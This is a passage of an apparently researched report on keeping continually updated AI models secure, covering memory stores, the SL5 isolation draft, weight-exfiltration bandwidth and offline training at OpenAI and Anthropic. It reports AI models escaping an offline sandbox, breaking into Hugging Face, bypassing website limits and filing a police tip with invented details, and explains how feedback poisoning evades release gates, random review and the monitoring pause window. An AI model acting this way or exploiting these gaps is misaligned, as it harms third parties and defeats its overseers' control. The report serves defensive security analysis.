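| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections as well | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Store built by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 |

Memory made little difference on the first attempt, when the agents had no earlier experience of a task, but more on later ones. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth.

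An agent with fixed weights can't undergo catastrophic forgetting, but it can still fail to find a rule or apply the wrong one. After solving a task with the help of corrections, Mistral Large solved it again on the next attempt only 65 percent of the time. It did so 88 percent of the time when it had learned from success and failure alone, though it then had fewer solutions to retain. Memory didn't clearly harm what the model could already do. Of the 13 tasks it solved without memory, it still solved 11 or 10 with memory, and the loss could be due to chance.

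The test favors memory because the same tasks come back four times and the feedback is always right. Each condition also ran only once, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. They argue that the rules are more than stored answers, partly because a different model can use them, but a list of answers would have helped that model too, since both models faced the same 97 tasks.

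Results on new requests are less encouraging. Li and colleagues tested four other memory systems on MemoryBench, and all four scored below the same model with no memory. With Qwen3, their average scores ranged from 43.0 to 47.5, compared with 49.2 for the model alone. Memory seems to work well when situations recur and someone supplies good corrections, but there is much less evidence that it helps with unfamiliar work.

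### A finished checkpoint and a growing store

A developer who relies on memory can finish training, put one checkpoint through the release gate and leave its weights unchanged. This meets two conditions for isolating the last stage, because the stage ends and produces a specific checkpoint.

However, the gate tests the model without the rules it will read later. A rule to approve refunds without checking receipts changes what an agent does, even though its weights stay the same. In the bank experiment, only automated filters reviewed the new rules. A developer with a strict gate would also need a way to keep reviewing the store for as long as it grows.

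The store also needs protection from theft, and it is tiny compared with the weights. At one rule per conversation, the 388 conversations in a condition produce at most 388 rules. If each rule is a thousand bytes, the whole store is under 0.4MB, so RAND's limit of 50GB a month on outgoing data would not prevent its theft.

A thief could use the memory store, a small text file, to make an open model outperform a frontier model without memory on these recurring tasks. Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 28.9 percent of the time with the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 24.8 percent of the time without memory.

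An air gap can't protect a store that agents read and write while they serve customers. A store shared between customers can also leak one customer's information to another. But staff can delete a bad rule from the store in seconds, whereas removing a bad lesson from the weights usually means more training or going back to an older checkpoint.

Some designs fall between the two approaches. In Google's Titans, as Transformer describes it, a small memory module updates its own weights during use while the larger core model stays frozen. A developer could still isolate the training of the core, but would have to decide whether the protected model includes the module's changing weights.

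### Stored logs and live users

Data for a scheduled training run must still be useful when the run begins. Several of these methods meet that condition, as the table shows.

| Method | Data it needs | Can training wait? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's live training | Reactions to the current version | No | Weights |
| Self-distillation, live version | The user's next message | No | Weights |
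| Self-distillation, logged version | Old conversations, even with other models | Yes | Weights |
| Selective updating | Old conversations with feedback | Yes | Two adapters |
| Online Experiential Learning | Trajectories from the latest release | Yes, until the next round | Weights |
| Memory | Verdicts or corrections | No training needed | Text store |

Training on stored logs also works in a commercial product. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent improved code completion in its CodeBuddy editor. The system waits until a programmer has finished with a spot in the code, then records the code left there. Another language model trims this to the length of one suggestion, and filters remove passwords and personal information. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the completion model to suggest that code in the first place.

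A programmer's finished code stays useful whichever model made the original suggestion, so these logs go out of date slowly. They are also plentiful, since more than 10,000 people used the product each day and made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million requests a day. The main training set had 50,000 examples, less than 2 percent of one day's requests.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. A model can raise this figure by making fewer suggestions, as Cursor's Tab did. But at Tencent the model's share of all code written also rose, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent, so its suggestions probably improved too. Dong and colleagues were improving their data processing throughout, so the rise shows the value of well-prepared logs more than the value of small monthly updates to the model.

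A developer also needs permission to train on what its users write. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its rules for consumer accounts, asking users to choose whether it could train future models on their chats and coding sessions. It said it would keep other users' data for 30 days but would keep the data of those who agreed for up to five years, which is more than enough time to include it in a scheduled training run.

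The change didn't apply to business customers or to companies that build on Anthropic's models through its API. Patel expects the most valuable lessons about how organizations operate to come from these customers' work, so laboratories have promised not to train on some of the data he says they throw away. For these customers, a memory store under their own control may be the easiest way for an agent to learn from their work.

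## How an isolation standard treats a model that keeps changing

The SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released in March 2026 as a preliminary draft (version 0.1), is the most detailed public attempt to write rules for isolating frontier models. It doesn't divide training into stages. Its strictest rules apply to any machine with direct access to a protected model's weights, whatever the machine uses them for.

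### A boundary around the weights

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is written as additions to SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head of security at Anthropic, but this doesn't imply that they endorse the draft.

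Thiergart and colleagues assume the attacker is a state operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The main asset to protect is a "covered model", a frontier model that has passed a capability threshold chosen by its developer.

There are two protected zones, one inside the other. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks. Developers use it for development, training and internal deployment. It can include several sites, even an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. The inner zone consists of weight enclaves, which hold every system that needs direct access to a covered model's weights. These include the systems that train, fine-tune or serve the model and those researchers use to study its internal workings. Less risky models and experiments run by AI agents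 stay in the outer zone.

Under partial isolation, the base model goes behind the air gap for post-training and the finished checkpoint comes out. Under the standard, a covered model stays in an enclave before, during and after post-training. The developer therefore doesn't have to specify when training ends, and a model that changes every five hours gets the same protection as one that hasn't changed for a year.

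The capability threshold could still make the distinction between training stages matter. If a base model falls below the threshold and only reinforcement learning lifts it above, a developer could argue for pretraining outside the SL5 Network. But a thief with good post-training methods could also lift the stolen base model above the threshold, so a careful developer would judge the base model by the capabilities it could reach after post-training. A model could also pass the threshold halfway through a run, when copies of a slightly earlier checkpoint are already on ordinary machines. It is safest to do the whole run in an enclave from the start.

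The six months needed to switch on SL5 cause a similar problem. In the six months before November 18, 2026, OpenAI made six of the releases listed earlier. A company on that schedule would have several recent models on ordinary servers by the time its enclaves were ready, and some might share a base model with the first one it protected. The SL5 Task Force writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research unless they change course.

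### One building for each enclave

Each enclave must be in a single physical facility. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether it needs its own building or just its own room or rack. A developer can have several enclaves at different sites but can't connect them directly by network. Under this rule, Cursor could not have trained Composer 2 the way it did, because each cluster would have needed its own enclave and Cursor could not have sent the new weights between them over a network.

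Transfers too large for an enclave's outbound limit must go on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that staff carry between sites. This is looser than RAND's 2024 advice, which let weights leave only in a device that could never output them, because anyone with the key can read an encrypted drive. The draft requires two people to authorize sensitive operations on weights. At least one must have the highest of its five staff clearances, which companies would grant after their own background checks. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against this attacker, and think governments may have to help.

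They also acknowledge that the rule could make training across distant sites infeasible. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is to run reinforcement learning at several sites and carry gradients (the directions in which to change the weights) between the sites on physical media once a day.

They don't work out the details, but a known method, DiLoCo, shows how it might be done. As MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains, DiLoCo lets each group of machines make many updates alone, for example 100, before exchanging results with the others. At ten minutes per update, a day of separate training would be 144 updates, not much more than 100.

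Suppose two enclaves start the day with the same weights and train separately. In the evening, couriers exchange drives containing the weight changes. In the simplest version, both sites then average the two models' weights and start the next day from the result. Each site generates rollouts from its own current weights, so its data stays fresh. But the two copies may learn different things during the day, and the averaged model may then perform poorly. If the couriers' trip takes six hours, the chips also either sit idle for a quarter of the day or keep training weights that will soon be replaced.

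Thiergart and colleagues ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough for this traffic. The draft already requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on links between sites in the outer zone, but the researchers aren't sure that even several such devices would stop an attack by a state.

### Signed code and the reward function

Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. The digital signature lets a chip check that a program is exactly the one someone approved. The rule covers all code on the AI chips, including the small programs that carry out individual operations. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

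A model can change often without breaking this rule, because weights and training data aren't programs. A developer could approve a training program once and run it on new data every five hours for months. The rule becomes harder to follow when the program itself has to change. When Composer started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, Cursor fixed it by changing the reward function. In an enclave, the new function would have to be tested and signed first. Meanwhile, the team would have to pause training or let the model keep learning the bad habit. The team could keep the reward settings in a data file that needs no signature, but a bad setting can do as much damage as bad code, so someone should approve the settings too.

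Reinforcement learning on coding tasks has a further problem, because the model writes and runs programs. Nobody can test and sign millions of these programs, so they can't run in the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues place AI-run research experiments in confined environments in the outer zone, and rollouts could use the same arrangement. The model's commands would leave the enclave and the results would come back. If each of a million rollouts sent out 5,000 tokens of commands, at five bytes per token, 25GB would leave the enclave. That is half of what RAND would let out of an isolated network in a month, though RAND's limit applies to the whole network and not to an enclave inside it.

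Even if a chip runs only signed, approved code, an attacker who controls the computer around it might run approved operations in an unusual order that leaks the weights. The draft suggests chips that accept operations only in an approved sequence, or larger bundled programs that developers have checked for leaks. It is an open question whether either would work for ordinary training and serving. The draft also calls for the AI chip itself to control how its memory is kept private, but current chips fall short of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to help.

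### How fast the weights could leave

The draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit should be low enough that stealing the weights would take too long to be useful, even if nobody noticed the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure, because the right one depends on the threat and the model's size. They assume that a covered model is much larger than anything that has to cross the boundary, and say that developers need other controls if it isn't.

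Sending out new weights breaks that assumption, because the thing that has to cross is the model. Take a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, or 1TB. Sending it to one outside site every five hours, or 18,000 seconds, takes an average of

1,000,000 MB ÷ 18,000 s ≈ 56 MB/s

Sending it every 90 days takes 0.13 MB/s, which is 432 times less. The table shows these schedules and two in between. Each rate is also the lowest network limit that would allow that schedule. The third column is based on RAND's advice that developers assume a thief can shrink the model to a tenth of its size.

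| New weights sent every | Average rate | Time to steal a copy a tenth the size | Deliveries in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 56 MB/s | 30 minutes | 432 |
| Day | 11.6 MB/s | 2.4 hours | 90 |
| Week | 1.7 MB/s | 17 hours | about 13 |
| 90 days | 0.13 MB/s | 9 days | 1 |

At 56 MB/s, a thief could take a full-sized copy of the model in five hours. The hardware only counts bytes, and byte counts don't distinguish an approved delivery from a theft. Even if real updates filled the connection, the thief could replace one of them with a stolen copy. Staff might notice that the update never arrived, but only after the copy had been taken.

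Even the slowest schedule in the table exceeds RAND's limit of 50GB a month. That limit averages about 0.02 MB/s, and sending the model every 90 days would need almost seven times as much. Under that limit, all of these schedules would need physical media, and the last column would give the number of trips. One trip a quarter is easy, but 432 a quarter would be a heavy burden, and each trip is another chance to lose the drive.

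### Ways to keep updating

A developer who wants frequent updates can avoid the limit by training and serving in the same enclave. New weights then never cross the boundary, so the developer can update the model as often as every five minutes. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues recommend putting systems that exchange a lot of data inside the enclave. The main drawback is that one site needs enough chips and power for the trainers, the generators and everyone who uses the model.

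The model's answers still have to reach staff in the outer zone. If RAND's monthly limit applied to the enclave, 10 billion tokens could leave each month, or 5 million for each person in a company of 2,000. AI agents could use that up quickly. One suggestion in the draft is to send out only the final answer, without the model's reasoning. Another is to send out a high-level plan for a less capable model to carry out.

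With this arrangement, even online RL could continue, as long as the users were the company's own staff. They would work in the SL5 Network, the enclave would record their reactions, and the model would learn from them. The standard therefore restricts where a model is used more than how often it changes.

Another option is to send only the changes, as Cursor did for Composer 2. Published estimates of Cursor's transfers range from about 5GB to 50GB. Sending 5GB every five hours takes 0.28 MB/s, and at that limit a thief would need about 42 days to take a full terabyte. With 50GB transfers, it would take about four days. Both are much better than five hours, but stealing a copy a tenth the size would take only about four days in the first case and ten hours in the second.

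The savings might also be smaller for live updates. Cursor's files recorded the changes from single training steps, which left most of the rounded weights unchanged. Cursor takes much larger steps in live training, so more weights would change. A person can't review such a file by reading it, since a list of changes looks much like a piece of the model. The site that receives the changes also needs a full copy of the model to apply them to. If that copy is on an ordinary server, a thief can steal it from there without breaking into the enclave.

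The simplest option is to send weights out less often. The developer then loses on-policy data from users at the other site but can still use methods that learn from stored logs. A developer could also combine the options by updating the model daily for staff inside the enclave and taking one tested checkpoint to another site each quarter.

### Why customers can't use the protected model

None of this helps a company that wants to sell a covered model to the public. Customers reach a model over the internet, and the SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts. When Thiergart and colleagues write about deployment, they mean use inside the company.

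They expect this to matter less over time. Their main use case is a laboratory close to automating AI research, where a model is worth more for the company's own research than as a product. The industry may be heading that way, but in 2026 the leading companies still sell access to very capable models. A company that applied the standard to its best model would have to keep that model for its own staff and sell a weaker one. It could distill the weaker model from the protected one, but the more ability it passed on, the closer the product would come to needing protection itself.

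A different kind of hardware might eventually allow public serving. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a "secure weight module", which puts the boundary around a device instead of a site. The module resembles RAND's proposed security module. It would have no general-purpose software and would accept only a few kinds of request. Developers would still need a safe way to load new weights into every device, which is much easier for a few releases a year than for five a day.

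RAND's more recent design for secure data centers relies on data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so it isn't meant for ordinary customers either.

### Bringing user data in

The developer can still use customers' interactions with a public model to help train the protected one, but only as stored logs. The developer would collect the logs outside and bring them to a staging area, which the draft requires to be physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors then scan them for content meant to corrupt or manipulate a model. Data that passes can enter the SL5 Network, and the rest is quarantined for people to review in full or by sample. The rule covers text, images, audio, video and code, with stricter checks for training data.

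The public never uses the covered model, so these logs would come from a different model than the one in training and would be off-policy however quickly they arrived. That rules out Cursor's method, but not methods that can learn from another model's logs, such as Tencent's.

Large volumes of data would be easier to bring in than to send out, since the bandwidth limit applies only to outgoing data. Review would be the slower step. Suppose a developer brings in a billion tokens and the detectors flag one in a thousand. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read the million flagged tokens, or about 750,000 words. That is manageable for a quarterly batch. If a billion tokens came in every five hours, ten people would have to read around the clock to keep up.

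### Poisoned feedback

The screening is there because outsiders can write part of the training data. In a poisoning attack, someone adds material to the data so that the trained model behaves the way they want. User feedback makes this easier, since anyone with an account can provide it.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an ordinary user could do to a model by writing prompts and rating the answers. The user couldn't edit the answers or access the training system. In the main experiments, the researchers got a model with 7 billion weights to produce a false claim some of the time and rated those answers positively. They then mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and trained the model on all of it.

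In one experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned to promote a false claim about a made-up animal. The model then picked the false claim on 51 to 65 percent of multiple-choice questions, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5 percent. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a release gate that checked only for lost abilities would have missed the problem.

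In a test with false financial news, mixing 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34 percent to 73 percent. The result suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, a developer can't rely on a large user base to dilute an attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, it generally went back to what it had known about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16 percent of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was the exception. After training with 200 poisoned examples, the model included a known security flaw in 60 percent of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already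 do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

When the researchers tried another common training method, the figures fell to 11 percent for multiple choice and 5 percent for open-ended answers. They call this comparable to the main result, which seems generous. They used small open models and had no access to the filters that commercial developers may use, so the study shows that this kind of attack is possible, but not how well it would work on a frontier product.

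Random checks would be a weak defense against so few examples. If a log contains 100 poisoned records and reviewers read a random 1 percent of it, the chance that they see none of the 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. This is true whether the log has ten thousand records or ten million. The reviewers would also have to recognize a poisoned record, and a single upvoted answer may look normal. Software that searches for many similar records would have a better chance, at least against a crude attack.

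Thiergart and colleagues don't claim that screening will stop a skilled attacker. They write that the best available defenses are insufficient and that a solution may never come. The draft has developers record which detector version screened each batch of data, so that they can rescreen it when the detectors improve. For a model that learns continually, this record is useful only if the developer also records which checkpoints each batch helped to train. If a new detector finds poison in a batch from March, the developer has to know which checkpoint to go back to, and everything the model has learned since that checkpoint is suspect.

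Partial isolation has a weakness here that the full standard doesn't. A developer who pretrains outside the air gap brings in a base model that carries the effects of whatever was in its training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines attackers who add text to ordinary websites through features that accept content from outsiders. All three formats of poisoned text that it tested strongly affected base models, although less of the effect survived supervised fine-tuning at larger scales. A detector in the staging area can search text for signs of an attack, but it can't search a trillion weights in the same way.

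## Training without internet access at OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it trains its frontier models without live internet access. The measure resembles the isolation in the SL5 draft, but its main purpose was to stop OpenAI's own models from breaking into other people's systems, rather than to prevent theft. A group of OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

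### The September pause and the restart

When OpenAI announced the restriction, it had already cut its frontier models off from the live web during training and given them an "offline world" instead, according to a company statement from the same day quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). On September 20, a model in training exploited a configuration error to escape this offline world and gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused frontier training to strengthen the containment. Its own tests found weaknesses, which it says it fixed. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

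Some news reports give a different order of events. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article, says the tests convinced OpenAI to adopt the new approach. But a model can escape from an offline environment only if one already exists, so the tests more likely strengthened an existing rule.

The September pause was OpenAI's second in a few months. The first came after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Together, the two pauses stopped at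 least some frontier reinforcement learning for about 25 days. The September pause took up 11 of the 75 days between the two Astra releases.

The September pause and the offline rule don't cover quite the same work:

| Work with frontier models | Part of the September pause? | Live internet access under the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| Evaluation | Yes | No, for most of it |
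| Internal inference | Yes | None in research; possible when staff use a model for practical work |
| Serving customers | Apparently not | Yes |

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, while the pause was still on, so it evidently kept serving and even launching finished models.

The rule has no end date. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI will block access until it feels it has adequate safeguards against unreleased models taking unapproved actions online. OpenAI bases the restriction on the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure. It can work on the first two, but other people run most of the internet. OpenAI may lift the rule once it trusts its models more, and the weights will still be worth stealing then, so a plan for protecting them shouldn't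 depend on the rule.

### A stored copy of the web

Models still use browsers, coding tools and simulated computers during training. When a model requests a web page, it gets a copy that OpenAI saved and indexed earlier. If it fills in a form on that page, nothing reaches the real site. UNN also mentions simulated versions of the internet, which OpenAI would need for anything that has to respond to the model, such as a shop's checkout.

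Storing a copy of the web inside the boundary helps meet one of the conditions for isolating a final stage, that few enough things cross the boundary for people to inspect them. A large reinforcement learning run can make millions of requests for web pages, and with a stored copy, none of them has to leave. The developer brings the pages in beforehand, in bulk, and can scan them at its own pace. Every attempt at a task also starts from the same pages, so attempts are easier to compare than on the live web, which keeps changing.

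A stored copy of web pages, however, goes out of date and has gaps. Suppose it contains 95 percent of the pages a model might need, and a research task requires 20 pages. If the gaps are spread at random, the chance that all 20 are there is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. OpenAI can choose tasks whose pages it has stored, but the model then trains on a narrower range of tasks than it will be given in use. The model may also learn habits that work only offline, a risk Cursor gave as one reason for training on real sessions.

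It is still unclear how models trained this way will compare with models that practiced on the live web. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 47 days after the restart, and OpenAI says it beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work. This is weak evidence that the rule hasn't stopped progress, because outsiders don't know how much of the model's training was offline.

### Anthropic's limits on evaluations

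Anthropic announced restrictions on internet access in its evaluations on October 9, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company restricted live access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline.

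Anthropic reviewed records of its models' behavior and found that Claude models had got around restrictions on real websites, including some government agencies' sites. In one run, a model submitted a police tip form with invented information, and the tip ended up as spam. If the model had used a stored copy of the page, the tip would not have reached the police.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, Anthropic announced that it is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around the limits on their tools. It also plans to move its internal AI agents to centralized infrastructure with strong isolation.

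A rule about internal evaluations also does not cover tests that other organizations run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Claude models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online. A developer that wants every test of an unreleased model to be offline needs its outside testers to agree to the same rule.

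### Containment and weight security

Developers may cut network connections to prevent a model from acting on the internet (containment) or to prevent thieves from stealing its weights (weight security). Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

A containment system has to control where even very small requests go and what they can do. RAND's limit of 50GB a month would greatly slow the theft of a large model, but it would still let out 100 million requests of 500 bytes each, which is plenty for attacking websites.

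Weight security has to stop thieves who may never run the model. For example, a thief could take over a researcher's account and copy a checkpoint as an ordinary file. Much of OpenAI's containment system would miss this. Its monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates, then passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. Copying a file generates no tokens, so these detectors would have nothing to inspect.

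A developer could protect a model's weights from theft without isolating the model from the internet, or the reverse. RAND's proposed security module would prevent anyone from extracting the weights, but the model inside could still browse the web if its operators allowed it. Conversely, a model could work in a perfect sandbox while hundreds of employees had access to its checkpoints.

Containing a model and securing its weights overlap when the model tries to copy its own weights to an outside machine. Cutting a cluster off from the internet also removes some routes that a human thief could use. OpenAI's change therefore probably improves weight security somewhat, but how much depends on who can still reach the cluster and from where.

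In an August 2026 statement, OpenAI listed "restricting internet access" and "further controlling access to model weights" as separate measures. Its most direct account of protecting weights is an older document, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, which outlines how it protects them in the systems it uses for training. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) lists some of the measures: researchers get only the access they need, several people have to approve access to sensitive resources, and internal and external teams test the defenses against theft. These are limits on people, and most of them would make sense whether or not the model could browse the web.

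Better oversight of a model can require giving more people access to it. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can get some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including model checkpoints. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. That seems well worth doing, but a security team should treat any new access to the checkpoints as a possible way to steal them. Letting the assessors query and study a checkpoint on OpenAI's machines would be safer than giving them a copy.

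OpenAI describes its training as offline, with no live internet access, but that isn't necessarily an air gap. After July, it cut many connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard. It has since tightened the network further, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes network and cloud perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". But a cluster with no internet access can still have links to a company's other networks. An air gap in the SL5 sense would rule out those links too, unless the other networks were also isolated.

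In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), 420 scientists define airgapping more loosely, as "disconnecting from the internet". They want organizations that develop, deploy or test models with strong hacking abilities to start with airgapping as the default. They want to contain the models and don't ask for protection against theft. Their recommendation goes further than OpenAI's rule because it covers deployment. A company that followed it strictly could not sell such a model over the internet until it had found another way to contain it.

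### Steven Adler's objection

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in October that air-gapping AI data centers would be very expensive. He said research teams would in effect have to move into the data centers, in Iowa or elsewhere. Thiergart had made a similar point about engineers and the desert. Adler also doubted that the security benefits would justify the expense for a company that did it alone.

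OpenAI's change suggests that, at least for containment, a company can take a model off the internet without taking its researchers off the network. OpenAI cut its models' access to the live web but let staff keep their remote access to the models. It restarted training after eleven days, which isn't long enough to move thousands of people to other states, so most of them presumably still work from their usual offices.

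That answer doesn't work for weight security. If a researcher can reach the training cluster from an office, a thief who controls the researcher's computer may be able to reach it too. Moving people to the data center is expensive because it removes this route. The SL5 draft's compromise is to put offices inside its isolated outer network and the weights in smaller enclaves, but the developer still has to build and staff that network.

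The benefits of containment are also easier to see than those of protecting weights from theft. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Better containment might have prevented each case. A theft of weights might never be discovered, which makes it harder to show that a given defense was justified. Anthropic's announcement shows that OpenAI isn't the only company taking models offline, though the two companies' rules cover different work.

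OpenAI says its containment work has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored models. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted by UNN said the company couldn't simply disconnect its models because training runs need many different tools and resources, and thousands of researchers are constantly building and changing the environments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* adds that the engineer considered the problem solvable. A rule freezing the software would hurt this kind of work more than a rule removing internet access, because researchers can keep changing an offline environment.

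### Research, internal deployment and external deployment

On November 18, OpenAI explained how its safeguards change as a model moves through three stages. A model needs to pass a safety review to reach the next stage.

- In **research**, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes. It relies mostly on the sandboxes and on monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model to behave well.
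- In **internal deployment**, employees use a model for practical work. They can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, on controls built into its systems, and on live monitoring.
- In **external deployment**, people and organizations outside the company can use the model.

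Research includes using a model as well as training it, so an employee who runs an experiment on a sandboxed model hasn't necessarily moved it to internal deployment. That depends on whether the model is doing practical work with wider access.

The order is clear when a model finishes training before anyone uses it for work, but less clear when staff use it while training continues. In July, OpenAI described something close to this second case, in which employees were using a model for long, open-ended tasks, including mathematical research. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that this use revealed behavior that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment, and then restored limited access. In effect, the model went from internal deployment to research and back. If the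 improvements involved more training, as seems likely, the restored model had different weights.

If a training run continues for weeks while employees use a copy of yesterday's checkpoint, the most sensible reading of OpenAI's stages puts the two copies in different stages. On that reading, the copies that generate rollouts are in research and stay offline, while the copy that helps employees is in internal deployment and can go online, and each gets safeguards that fit what it can access.

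That works for containment, which depends on access, but not for weight security. The two copies differ by only a day of training, so they would be almost equally valuable to a thief. A developer who guarded the research copy closely but left the employees' copy on ordinary servers would gain very little security. A weight enclave avoids this problem by protecting both copies.

Frequent updates would also make the review between the stages harder. If employees get a new checkpoint every day, OpenAI has to review each one or let one review cover a whole series. Daily reviews would take a lot of work, and a single review could miss a fault that appears on the tenth day. According to IT之家, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing more output within 35 seconds of a stop order, but someone still has to notice the fault first. Under the procedure OpenAI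 described in August, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work, so a model could keep running for about an hour after the system flagged it.

Using employees' sessions as rollouts would also mix the stages, because the model would be in training and on the live internet at the same time, which the offline rule is meant to prevent. OpenAI could instead save the sessions and bring them into the research environment later. Training would stay offline, but the data would come from an older version of the model.

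### User data under an offline rule

The same approach works for customers' data. OpenAI can record conversations on its public servers, filter them and copy them into an offline cluster. The model in training reads them as stored text and can't contact anyone. An offline run could use the thumbs-up signal from the GPT-4o update, and Tencent's method of learning from programmers' finished code would also work offline. So could OpenAI's tests on recent conversations, since the model only has to respond to stored messages.

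Online RL is harder to fit in, because a cluster with no internet connection can't answer the live users it depends on.

A developer could try to get around this by calling every update a deployment. The training programs would never connect to the internet. They would produce a checkpoint, which would pass a safety review and move to the public servers. Users would react to it, and the developer would carry records of their reactions back to the training programs for the next update.

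On Cursor's schedule, however, this would require a safety review every five hours and defeat the purpose of the rule. OpenAI keeps models offline during training because it can't yet rely on their alignment, and a checkpoint that was in training an hour ago doesn't become more trustworthy when it moves to another server. If it's a coding agent, users may also give it tools and an internet connection.

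A developer could switch off the model's web access and still collect live feedback from its own employees, as the SL5 draft would allow, but they would supply far too little data for a training update. If 2,000 employees each reacted to 50 answers a day, the developer would get 100,000 reactions a day. Detecting a difference of one percentage point between two styles of answer takes about 40,000 reactions, so a day's feedback would be enough for only two such comparisons.

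## When a changed model counts as a new one

A developer who isolated only the last stage of training would need a rule for which later changes to the weights require putting the model back behind the air gap. Regulators and AI companies have had to write similar rules, because they require tests and reports for each model and the models keep changing. Some apply to everything that comes from one pretraining run, which EU regulators call the model's lifecycle. Others apply to a single release, training run or checkpoint.

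### The European Commission's lifecycle

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models, including assessing severe risks and keeping the model secure. The European Commission enforces these duties and explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

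The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to "begin at the start of the large pre-training run", because distillation, merging and rounding the weights make it hard to say where a model begins and ends. Whatever the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) does to the model after that point is part of "the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), reads this to mean that a provider's own updates never create a new model.

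By this definition, the GPT-4o updates were all one model, assuming they shared a base. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is the same model as anything OpenAI later trains from its base. Distilled models are harder to classify. A student model with its own large pretraining run seems to have its own lifecycle, but the Commission doesn't say so.

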